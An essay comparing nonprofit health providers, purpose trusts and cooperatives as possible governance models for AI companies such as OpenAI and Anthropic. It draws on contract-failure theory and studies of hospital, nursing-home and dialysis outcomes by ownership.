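# Nonprofit Health Providers, Public-Interest Trusts and Data Cooperatives as Models for Governing AI Companies

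## The institutions being compared and the claim behind the comparison

Some lawyers, charities and writers on business ownership want to govern the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence with institutions borrowed from other fields, usually health care. In the United States, nonprofits run many hospitals and some health insurers, and state attorneys general supervise them as charities. Outside health care, trusts and foundations hold the controlling votes in some businesses, and cooperatives let customers, workers or farmers elect the board. Newer proposals would have trusts and cooperatives manage personal data, which AI companies use to train their systems.

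Some AI companies already use parts of the idea. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has given a trust the power to elect most of its directors.

Anyone who recommends such an institution for AI relies on an argument with three premises, though few people write all of them down:

1. The arrangement solved a stated problem in health care or in some other field.
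2. AI developers pose the same problem.
3. The arrangement would still work if AI developers adopted it.

A comparison between AI companies and other institutions can fail in several independent ways. Suppose nonprofit hospitals treat patients better than for-profit ones, because patients cannot judge their own care and a hospital without owners has less reason to skimp on it. That supports the case for a nonprofit AI developer only if chatbot users are in much the same position as patients. If the main worry is harm to strangers, such as an attacker using a model against a power grid, the hospital record is evidence about a different problem. Even where the problem matches, a developer without shareholders has to raise more money than any community hospital has needed.

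Each later section tests these premises for one concept: the profit-distribution ban, capital, control, charitable assets, votes held in trust, membership, data stewardship, and enforcement.

### Five legal forms

An ordinary company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and receive whatever profits the company pays out. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that when safety and profit conflict, directors are supposed to put shareholders' returns first under American corporate law, especially Delaware's. Courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions, so managers have considerable room to be cautious in practice. But most of the pressures on them, legal and otherwise, push towards profit.

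A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The glasses retailer Warby Parker is an example. The form grew out of a certification scheme for socially minded businesses run by the nonprofit B Lab. Maryland passed the first law allowing such companies in 2010, and Delaware later passed its own. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Jens Dammann warned against mistaking a PBC for a nonprofit, since a PBC can pay its profits to shareholders like any other company.

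Commentators disagree about how much the PBC form changes. Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, calls it a firm step away from maximizing investors' gains. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that a company can use the public as a pretext, and that statements of purpose and disclosure duties will do little to stop it. But Kelly also regards the form as only a beginning, and wants people committed to the mission to hold most of the board seats.

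A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners or insiders. Lawyers call this the non-distribution constraint. A community hospital with money left over at the end of the year can build a ward or forgive unpaid bills, but it cannot declare a dividend. It has no shareholders, so its board usually chooses its own successors. A nonprofit may also own shares in a for-profit company. The constraint then binds only the nonprofit, so the company can distribute profits to its other investors. OpenAI has used this arrangement since 2019.

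In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, such as a company's voting shares, to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. A purpose trust has held all the voting stock of Patagonia, the clothing maker, since 2022, while profits the business does not need go to a separate nonprofit. A foundation can hold the shares instead. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that foundation-owned companies are popular in Denmark, where the rules encourage them, and uncommon in the United States, where tax law discourages them.

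A cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each however much business they do with it. A credit union, for example, is a bank whose customers elect the board. In other cooperatives, the members are workers or farmers. In a data cooperative, members pool information about themselves and decide together who may use it.

### Profits, appointments and lawsuits

An ordinary shareholder has the right to share in the profits, vote for directors, and sue directors who breach their duties. Other forms of organization can divide these rights among different people.

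| Form | Who may receive profits | Who appoints the directors | Who can sue over the board's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| PBC | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | Nobody | Usually the sitting board | Mainly the attorney general |
| Company whose votes a purpose trust holds | Holders of the other shares | The trustees | Shareholders; an enforcer can sue the trustees |
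| Cooperative | Members, usually according to use | Members, one vote each | Members |

The rows for the ordinary company and the PBC are identical. PBC law changes what directors must consider but not who chooses them or who can sue them, which is why McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect little from it. They have more hope for arrangements that change who holds power over the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated these rights further than a plain PBC would. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took 26% of the shares when the company reorganized in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints every director, so the other shareholders appoint none, despite having a claim on nearly three-quarters of the profits. The Foundation's power comes from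 a special share, not its 26% stake, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, so it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board.

Anthropic uses five classes of stock to separate voting power from claims on profits, as Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Two of the classes consist of a single share with no claim on profits. One of these shares lets the trust elect a majority of the board, and the other gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Partners such as Amazon and Google hold stock with full financial rights but no ordinary vote. At the price of Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, Amazon's and Google's stakes were worth more than $100 billion each, according to The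 Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### The AI companies' own forms

Two of the best-known American AI developers have unusual structures, and two others are part of ordinary companies. Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June. OpenAI had also planned a listing, but NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled one out for the year.

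| Developer | Form in December 2026 | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit's control; unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since 19 November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven; the founders' vote decides the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | SpaceX's shareholders |

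These differences in form may matter less than they seem. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that each professes to benefit humanity in nearly the same words. She concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their form. Three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same capital, customers and engineers, so the comparison cannot show whether these forms are weak in themselves or whether any form would fail in this market. This matters to anyone deciding whether to copy a hospital's constitution, because if the market is the cause, an arrangement with an excellent record in health care could still fail in AI.

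### Who draws the comparison

The comparison with health care comes chiefly from California, where two nonprofit health insurers, Blue Cross of California and Health Net, became for-profit businesses in the 1990s and endowed charitable foundations with much of their value. The coalition now called Eyes on OpenAI, which has more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic members, wanted the same for OpenAI. In San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the coalition argued that the law already bound OpenAI's assets to a charitable purpose. The company's estimated value was then as much as $157 billion. The coalition's public statement, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, cited both insurers as precedents. The consumer group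 Public Citizen made a similar argument in its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, which called Blue Cross perhaps the key precedent.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* that the insurers' foundations, which she takes as the precedent, were independent of the companies whose wealth they received. In her view, OpenAI's Foundation is not independent, because it shares leaders with the company and its money depends on the company. The coalition had asked for assets to be transferred to an independent nonprofit, but Bonta's 2025 agreement with OpenAI did not require this.

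Both insurers are good precedents for the claim that a nonprofit's wealth can stay with the public after its business turns commercial. They are much weaker support for the claim that a foundation can influence how the business behaves. A foundation that gives away an insurer's money has no say in how the insurer treats patients, and a fully independent OpenAI foundation of that kind would have had no say over the release of a model. Both critics and admirers of the coalition tend to treat the two claims as one.

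Robert Ross links the insurers directly to OpenAI's deliberations. He is a former head of the California Endowment, one of the foundations that the Blue Cross conversion created, and in April 2025 OpenAI appointed him to a commission to advise its nonprofit. The other members were the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, the college-funding executive Monica Lozano and the attorney Jack Oliver, with Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, as convener. The Endowment itself had signed the petition described in San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, which urged Bonta to intervene. The commission's timing drew suspicion because OpenAI was then planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) expressed doubt that philanthropy was the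 only motive.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI’s Nonprofit (2025) spent three months hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organizations. It then made ten recommendations, which fall roughly into these groups:

- **Control and law.** The nonprofit's board should owe its highest loyalty to the mission, with strict rules on conflicts of interest and guaranteed money from the for-profit business. OpenAI should put a fair value on the assets it transfers, and should treat supervision by the attorneys general of California and Delaware as a strength.
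- **Spending.** The nonprofit should start an emergency fund for community groups, teach people about AI, invest in schools, housing and health care, and set term limits for the staff who award grants.
- **Participation.** It should set up formal channels for public feedback and show what the feedback changed.

The commission also suggested supporting data trusts that residents govern and requiring that a human always lead the nonprofit. It wanted AI to be governed by those who bear its risks, but none of its ten recommendations gives the public a vote or a seat on the board. The plan therefore leaves out the members' vote, which is central to a cooperative.

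The recommendations did not bind OpenAI, as Newsday noted when the commission reported in July 2025. OpenAI (2025) had already settled the largest question in May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, so the commission's call for nonprofit control endorsed a decision the company had already made. OpenAI's board thanked the members, and the company promised to keep listening but did not commit to any single recommendation. In October it presented its plans for the Foundation as building on the commission's work.

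Writers on alternative ownership discuss OpenAI alongside other models. Julie Menter of Transform Finance, an organization that promotes businesses run for workers, consumers or communities, lists foundation ownership, purpose trusts and "golden shares", which carry a veto over certain decisions. She was writing after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors, most notably Microsoft. She concluded that structure is necessary to protect a mission but not sufficient, because a board may be unable to use its formal powers. Kelly prefers "mission shares", which carry extra votes and cannot be sold, modeled on those of the New York Times. Anthropic's trust now has something similar.

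McDonnell and Rozenshtein also point out that a careful AI developer protects nobody from a catastrophe that a careless rival causes. Nonprofit hospitals do not face this problem in the same form, because a careful hospital helps its own patients even if another hospital in town is careless. They conclude that unusual governance structures might need government help, such as lighter rules or preference in public contracts, but warn that regulators could come to trust these structures too much.

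OpenAI and Anthropic have given different reasons for their structures. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that no existing form balanced its mission with its need for capital, and it capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. By December 2024 it was saying publicly that investors wanted conventional shares. Michael Dorff, a corporate law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that he found it hard to believe such a generous limit could put investors off. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that some of the company's decisions will have consequences far beyond its own business, and that it wanted directors with reason to weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. The lawyers who helped design the trust were more guarded, writing in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the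 company saw it as a "modest experiment".

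## Why health care has so many nonprofits, and whether the reason applies to AI

Only about one in five American hospitals is for-profit (1,214 of 6,093, according to Hwang and Lund's 2025 paper *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*). Federal, state and local governments run about 1,100, and nearly all the rest are nonprofits. Carmakers are almost never nonprofits, and economists and lawyers have argued for sixty years about why hospitals so often are. Their answers bear on AI because they identify which faults in a business a ban on paying out profits can correct.

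### Patients who cannot judge their care

The economist Kenneth Arrow opened the discussion in 1963 with *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. He observed that a patient buys treatment without knowing whether it will work, from a doctor who knows far more about it. Nobody can try out an operation first, and serious illness is too rare for people to learn from experience. Arrow argued that people cope by expecting doctors to put the patient's welfare ahead of their own income. He thought the same expectation favored nonprofit hospitals, because profit-making in medicine aroused suspicion among patients and the doctors who referred them.

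*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, published by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann in 1980, turned this suspicion into a general theory. Competition disciplines a seller only if buyers can compare offers, agree on terms, and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. When they can't, a profit-seeking seller can cut quality unnoticed, which Hansmann called contract failure. Nursing homes were one of his main examples. A resident may be too frail to judge the care, complain about it or move elsewhere, and the insurer paying for it has less at stake than the resident.

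In Hansmann's account, nonprofit status adds a promise to the sales contract that the organization will spend everything it earns on the service. The law backs this promise with the non-distribution constraint, under which managers may receive salaries, benefits and limited bonuses but may not take home money saved by lowering the quality of care.

Hansmann accepted that managers without a profit motive may waste money, so he expected the nonprofit form to make sense only where the protection is worth more than the waste. In a 1981 reply to a critic, he stressed that contract failure is much weaker among nonprofits that sell services, as most hospitals do, than among those that live on donations. Patients can see at least some of what they are paying for, while donors to famine relief cannot see whether the food arrives. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, wanted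 to apply the idea only to donors. Hospitals may be nonprofit partly for historical reasons, since many began as charities for the poor and kept the form once paying patients replaced the donors.

AI companies live on sales and investment, so any argument from contract failure has to rely on its weaker version.

### A manager's choice in numbers

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why even a selfish founder might accept the ban on distributing profits. In their model, the founder chooses a legal form, sells a service and collects the price, then decides how good the service will be. No court can verify its quality. Cutting quality saves money but gives the founder a bad conscience or a damaged reputation. An owner can keep the saving as cash. The head of a nonprofit can take it only as perks, such as shorter hours or a better office, which are worth less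 to them than the same amount of cash.

Suppose that skimping on one patient's care saves $10, and that whoever decides to skimp finds the guilt and lost reputation as bad as losing $6. An owner keeps the $10 and comes out $4 ahead, so he skimps. A nonprofit manager can take the savings only as perks. If she values those at half their cost, she gains $5 and ends up $1 worse off, so she doesn't skimp. She doesn't have to be kinder than the owner, because guilt and lost reputation matter equally to both.

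If the saving rises to $20, the nonprofit manager's perks are worth $10, which is more than the $6, so both managers cut and the commitment fails.

| Saving from the cut | Owner's net gain | Nonprofit manager's net gain | Who cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | −$2 | −$4 | Neither |
| $10 | $4 | −$1 | The owner only |
| $20 | $14 | $4 | Both |

In general, call the saving *S*, the manager's personal cost *b*, and the fraction of a dollar that survives as perks *d*. The owner cuts when *S* is greater than *b*, while the nonprofit manager cuts when *dS* is greater than *b*, or *S* is greater than *b/d*. With these figures the thresholds are $6 and $12, and the ban changes behavior only for savings between them.

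Glaeser and Shleifer let quality vary by degrees, so *b* becomes the personal cost of each unit of quality lost. If *c′(q)* is the cost of the last unit of quality, the owner chooses the quality at which *c′(q)* = *b*, and the nonprofit chooses the quality at which *c′(q)* = *b/d*. Because *b/d* is greater than *b* and each further improvement costs more than the one before, the nonprofit chooses a higher quality.

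A founder can strengthen the commitment by picking managers who care little for perks. Glaeser and Shleifer mention governing boards of donors, and religious orders whose rules restrict what members may consume. If managers value perks at only a fifth of their cost, a $20 saving is worth $4 to them, and the commitment holds for any saving up to $30. Warren suggests in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* that perks may also lose value as they accumulate, since a person can enjoy only so many offices. If so, a nonprofit would resist large temptations better than the last row of the table implies.

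A selfish founder accepts the ban on distributing profits because customers can see these incentives too, and pay more when they trust the seller. Suppose patients will pay $100 for care they trust and $88 for care they expect to be trimmed, and that full care costs $90 to provide and trimmed care $80. An owner who trims care earns $8, minus $6 for guilt and lost reputation, which leaves $2. A nonprofit manager who provides full care does better, with a $10 surplus to spend on perks that are worth $5 to the manager.

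But if full care costs only $50 and trimmed care $40, the owner is left with $42 and the nonprofit manager with perks worth $25. The founder then does better with a for-profit, even if patients would trust the nonprofit completely. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This fits hospitals, most of which have thin margins. It also suggests that a company expecting enormous profits from AI is less likely to accept the ban on distributing profits and keep to it.

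The commitment also depends on the founder being unable to convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company later and take the accumulated profits. In 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricted what a converted hospital could do with the money, though they acknowledged some abuses.

### Doubts about the theory

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (American Business Law Journal, 2026) disputes this kind of reasoning. It argues that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating is the wrong test, because both will do whatever suits them best, and nonprofit managers want leisure as well as money. It concludes that both will cheat, since poor service takes less effort, and that buyers who expect cheating will pay only for the lowest quality.

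The objection has force against the $10 case. If the cut also spares the nonprofit manager $2 worth of effort, the total gain is $7 and the care gets worse. But the owner saves the effort too. The two thresholds drop from $6 and $12 to $4 and $8, and between them the nonprofit still behaves better. What the theory cannot do without is the $6. If managers of every kind feel no guilt and fear no loss of reputation, a ban on dividends will not make them honest. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much conscience and reputation weigh, and algebra cannot settle it. (How hospitals have behaved in practice is a matter of measurement.)

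Critics also doubt that buyers notice whether a provider is a nonprofit. In a 2008 study of nonprofits that mention their status in advertising, Malani and David argued that the status does not work as a signal of quality. Hwang and Lund suspect that patients choosing a hospital look at its distance from home, its links with doctors they know, and whether it takes their insurance. Patients can also consult ratings and accreditation reports that hardly existed when Hansmann wrote. If few patients trust a hospital more because it is a nonprofit, a selfish founder cannot charge a higher price by choosing that form. The people running a nonprofit would still be less tempted to cut quality, since that does not depend on what patients believe.

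Glaeser and Shleifer do not think tax privileges are the main explanation for nonprofits. John Muir founded the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in 1892, well before the United States had a lasting income tax. Volunteers, who cannot deduct their time, supply nearly 40% of the work nonprofits do.

Hwang and Lund raise a different difficulty: the form also appears where buyers can judge what they are getting. A foundation owns 99.9% of the German car-parts maker Mahle, and a trust holds most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. Hansmann himself, writing later with the economist Steen Thomsen, conceded that customers are not unusually ignorant about beer, container shipping and hearing aids, the typical products of Denmark's foundation-owned companies.

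Hwang and Lund's own explanation is purpose. A cause that employees believe in can direct managers, motivate staff and give outsiders a standard to hold them to, and so do some of what shareholders do in other companies. The ban on paying out profits helps by making the cause believable. They therefore expect pure nonprofits in businesses with thin margins, an obvious mission, and buildings that donors or lenders will pay for, such as hospitals and schools. Where a business needs a lot of outside capital, they expect a foundation to control a company that has investors, as at the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. They put OpenAI in that group.

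This fits the pattern across industries better than contract failure does. But part of Hwang and Lund's puzzle comes from counting foundation-owned companies together with hospitals. Hershey pays dividends to outside shareholders, so the ban on distributing profits applies only to the trust that controls it, and presumably nobody buys the chocolate because of the trust. Such companies are good evidence that a business can operate without shareholder control, but much weaker evidence of why a sick person might prefer a hospital that has no owners.

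### Users of a medical chatbot

Much like the patients Arrow described, someone who asks a chatbot whether a chest pain can wait until Monday cannot judge the answer and may never learn whether it was right. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list bad health advice among the harms AI systems can do to individuals. Once the user has paid for a subscription, the company could answer her with a cheaper model or spend less on checking medical answers, and she would be unlikely to notice. Glaeser and Shleifer analyze this kind of hidden choice. If she uses a free version funded by advertising, the advertisers have even less interest in the quality of the advice than Hansmann's insurers had.

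So contract failure exists in AI, but the remedy may not have to be a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer ask why there are nonprofit hospitals but not nonprofit doctors. They answer that patients can switch doctors or get a second opinion, and that doctors do not depend on donations. A chatbot is more like a doctor than a hospital, because users can get a second opinion from a rival in a minute, often for free. However, two systems trained on similar text may well make the same mistake.

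Outsiders can also put thousands of medical questions to a chatbot and publish the results, but they cannot test a surgeon this way. Similarly, most diamond buyers cannot judge a stone, but jewelers remain ordinary businesses because the Gemological Institute of America grades the stones. The institute is a nonprofit, which Glaeser and Shleifer attribute partly to the need to assure buyers that sellers have not corrupted it. By the same logic, the case for banning profits may be stronger for organizations that test AI models than for companies that sell them.

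### Rivals, and staff who own shares

A laboratory manager may consider skipping two months of safety tests to release a model before a competitor does. A ban on dividends leaves most of the pressure to do so in place. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) names competition, profit and speed as the incentives that pull AI development away from safety, and the ban addresses only profit.

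Competition may also lower the manager's personal cost in the example, because a manager who believes that a rival will release an equally risky model anyway may feel less guilt about going first. If that cost falls from $6 to $4, the $5 of perks is enough, and the nonprofit cuts the tests as an owner would. Surplus money in a hospital might buy a manager a nicer office, but in an AI laboratory it buys computing power and researchers, which may be exactly what the manager wants. Legal scholars have long worried about managers who expand an organization for the sake of running a bigger one. If the head of a laboratory values a dollar of extra computing at 90 cents, the threshold for cutting the tests falls from $12 to about $6.70, and the ban has almost no effect.

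Employees are a further complication, because the theory of nonprofits holds that the form protects them. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that staff who develop skills useful to only one employer risk a pay cut later, and that a nonprofit has less reason to impose one. *Thanks for nothing* (2010) describes another group of theories, in which nonprofit status is a promise by management that helps to stop staff from free-riding on their colleagues. People may work harder, or for less, if they know that no owner will profit from their sacrifice.

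Shares in the business undo much of this. A for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, as at OpenAI, can still pay its engineers in stock. An engineer who holds one ten-thousandth of the shares gains $100,000 on paper when the company's value rises by $1 billion, and she can eventually spend it on whatever she likes. She therefore has an owner's financial incentive on a smaller scale, and she may have some power to act on it. In 2023, OpenAI employees with money at stake joined the pressure on the board to bring Sam Altman back.

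An AI lab could refuse to issue shares, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect for-profit rivals to lure its engineers away with higher pay or the chance to build bigger systems sooner. Hospitals rarely face this problem, because few nurses could get rich from stock by moving to another hospital.

Owning shares gives staff some reason to be careful, since a scandal lowers the share price. But the price reflects harm to other people only to the extent that it costs the company money, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

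### Harm to strangers

Suppose a company releases a model and an attacker uses it to shut down a city's water supply. The model did what its user asked, so no contract failed. The people without water were not party to the transaction, so economists call their loss an externality. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as a whole as "one giant negative externality", ranging from bad health advice to threats to humanity.

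The main objection to borrowing the nonprofit form from health care is that the ban on paying out profits protects customers, while the greatest fears about AI concern harm to other people. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders accept the ban because customers will pay more for quality they cannot check. If customers do not value that quality, for-profit companies take over the market. Few customers will pay much extra for a model that is harder to use against somebody else, so the market gives a developer little reason to accept limits that protect other people.

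Loyalty to customers can even increase harm to other people. A doctor who gives antibiotics to every patient who asks will satisfy those patients but also help breed resistant infections. Similarly, some users want a chatbot that refuses fewer requests, and a developer devoted to its users might oblige them.

Despite this objection, the ban gives strangers some protection because it lowers the personal value of every saving, whoever bears the harm. A nonprofit manager who could save $10 by skipping a test for dangerous misuse still gets only $5 worth of perks from it. But the $6 personal cost of causing harm, through lost reputation and guilt, may be smaller when the victims are strangers. Reputation suffers only if somebody traces the harm back to the model, and people tend to feel less guilt about distant strangers than about a patient down the corridor. If the personal cost is only $3,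 the nonprofit manager skips the test as readily as an owner would. The protection therefore depends on managers who care about outsiders or expect to be blamed.

Defenders of the nonprofit form reply that a charitable purpose can cover the whole public. A hospital's purpose is usually to care for its patients or community, but the law allows broader purposes. Hwang and Lund note that Anthropic's trustees have a duty to advance the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and humanity includes people who do not use AI products. A founder who values those people's safety can write such a duty into the purpose even if customers do not value it.

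That answers the objection in principle, but the safeguard then depends on the nonprofit's purpose rather than on its ban on paying profits to insiders. An auditor can check whether a nonprofit has broken that ban, but it is harder to establish whether releasing a model this month served humanity. Humanity includes patients who might benefit from drugs the model helps discover as well as people whose water supply might stop, so a board could cite the same purpose for releasing the model or for holding it back. Hwang and Lund recommend a purpose that is specific as well as authentic. "Treat the sick of this county" is specific enough for a hospital's staff and neighbors to notice when managers stray from it.

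An AI developer could write something comparable, such as a duty not to release any model that fails a stated test for helping with attacks on essential services. Trustees could check compliance, and employees would know when the company had broken the duty. But the tests would go out of date as models improved, so somebody would need the power to rewrite them, and could use that power to weaken them.

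## How nonprofit health providers behave compared with for-profit ones

Researchers can't randomly assign hospitals to owners, so they estimate the effect of ownership in two ways. Some compare nonprofit and for-profit providers, adjusting for how sick the patients are. Others follow the same providers before and after a change, such as a new payment or a sale. Side-by-side comparisons are more common. They are also easier to get wrong, because for-profit hospitals tend to be in different places, are less often teaching hospitals, and may take different patients.

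### Hospitals side by side

The best-known comparison is a 2002 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by the Canadian physician P.J. Devereaux and colleagues. *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of such reviews, reports that patients at for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death across 14 American studies that adjusted for other differences, with a margin of error from 0.3% to 3.8%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. A separate study of 1.6 million patients found that the risk of death around birth was 9.5% higher at for-profit hospitals.

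Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, doubted that anyone could reduce this literature to one number. Most of the 31 studies of patient outcomes they gathered showed no statistically significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. They also objected to how Devereaux's team pooled its studies. Those studies covered "more than 26,000 hospitals", but the United States has fewer than 6,000, so the same hospitals, and perhaps the same patients, were counted several times. The team also based its margin of error on the number of patients, which makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. Ownership is a characteristic of the hospital, so a million patients in ten hospitals give only ten observations of ownership.

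Eggleston and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to differences in method. A third of the studies ignored patients' other illnesses, and these found worse outcomes at for-profits. Studies that adjusted for other illnesses found no significant gap, though they had weaknesses such as older data. Studies of heart conditions tended to favor nonprofits. Gaps were smaller in data from the 1990s than in data from the 1980s, which fits the idea that competition was making hospitals more alike. Most of the correlations between ownership and outcomes were below 0.10, so in most cases ownership accounted for less than 1% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The published version of their review still concluded that ownership and quality were related in several contexts.

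The newest large comparison suggests that the gap, if it was closing, has opened again. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 17,368 nurses with 2024 records from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. The records covered more than 1.17 million admissions to 941 hospitals in ten states. After adjustment, patients with conditions such as pneumonia or stroke were 1.13 percentage points more likely to die within 30 days at a for-profit hospital, and surgical patients were 0.48 points more likely. About 9% of all the patients died, so in relative terms these gaps are several times larger than Devereaux's 2%.

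Differences in nurse staffing accounted for 40% to 45% of the extra deaths in their model. At the for-profits, 71% of nurses said their staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at the nonprofits. The for-profits had an average operating margin of 6.9%, while the nonprofits lost 1.8%. This looks very much like the hidden cut in quality that Hansmann described, since patients choosing a hospital cannot see how many patients each nurse will have. Two of the studies that Devereaux's team pooled also suggest that staffing explains part of the excess risk. Adjusting for staffing reduced that risk from 6% to 4% in one study and from 3% to 1% in the other.

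But McHugh and colleagues relied on nurses' own judgment of their workload and on a single year of data. Sicker patients, or illnesses that the records miss, could explain part of the gap. A study of American heart-attack patients, *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found that for-profit hospitals had a slightly lower death rate (6.26% against 6.53%) and that the first stay there cost about $4,300 less. But a larger share of their patients were readmitted within 30 days, and the death rate excludes deaths after discharge.

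### Nursing homes and dialysis

Contract failure should be worst in nursing homes, so theory predicts the largest gap there. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 articles. All statistically significant comparisons favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the articles and for-profit homes in three. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had 11% more or better-qualified staff. Their residents had 9% lower odds of a pressure ulcer, a wound that bedridden people develop when nobody moves them often enough. Nonprofits also did better on physical restraints and on faults found by inspectors, but chance could explain both differences.

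A later discussion, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, cites the reviewers' estimate that if all nursing homes were nonprofit, there would be about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers in the United States and 600 fewer in Canada. The estimate assumes that ownership causes the whole difference and that converted homes would behave like today's nonprofits.

Results from other countries vary. In Australia, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* reports a 13% higher risk of death in for-profit homes in cities and 17% in nearby regional areas, but no difference in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. A Swedish study, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit operators, most of whom work in publicly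 owned buildings. In Germany, *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* compared 10,168 homes and found that for-profits had lower quality mainly among the cheaper homes. The differences were small, and ownership and price together explained only about 3% of the variation in quality. One possible explanation is that for-profit homes with low daily rates have little besides care to cut in order to make a profit.

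Research on dialysis shows that side-by-side comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit providers can mislead. Devereaux's team pooled eight studies and found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit centers. A later study, *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities*, followed patients who began treatment between 1998 and 2003 and found similar risks at both types of center. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* initially found 5% fewer hospital admissions among patients of nonprofit centers, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for region, how long the center had had the same owner, and whether a kidney specialist had seen the patient before dialysis began. Nonprofit centers seem to have been getting patients who had received better care before dialysis.

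### The same hospitals after a new payment

A change that affects every hospital at once avoids part of this problem. In 1990 Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, paid California's hospitals only about 80% of what its patients cost them. That year the state created a program to pay extra to hospitals where poor patients accounted for at least 25% of costs. The bonus ranged from $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. A typical hospital just below the threshold could collect $3 million by attracting a few more poor patients.

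In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan followed 397 hospitals through the change that made Medicaid patients profitable. He found that both nonprofit and for-profit private hospitals sought out these patients and left the uninsured to government hospitals. Within five years, the government hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from over 42% to 29%, while their share of the uninsured rose from 38% to 48%.

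| | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the bonus | Strong | About as strong | None |
| Rise in net worth per $100 of bonus | $100 | $85 | No significant rise |
| What happened to the money | Mostly became financial assets | Mostly became financial assets | Local governments cut their subsidies by as much |

The $15 difference is within the margin of error. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofit hospitals responded to money as readily as those running for-profits, and were no more altruistic. The state wanted hospitals to take Medicaid patients, so the last row is more damaging. The nonprofits mostly saved a windfall that was intended to improve care for the poor. Infant mortality did not fall faster in the areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

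However, this was a severe test. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the ban on distributing profits changes behavior only when the temptation is moderate, and $3 million for a few extra patients is a large temptation. California may also be unusual. Eggleston and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals there provided about as much unprofitable care as nonprofits, whereas in Florida they provided much less, so a study set in Florida might have had a different result.

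### Insurers and hospitals that changed hands

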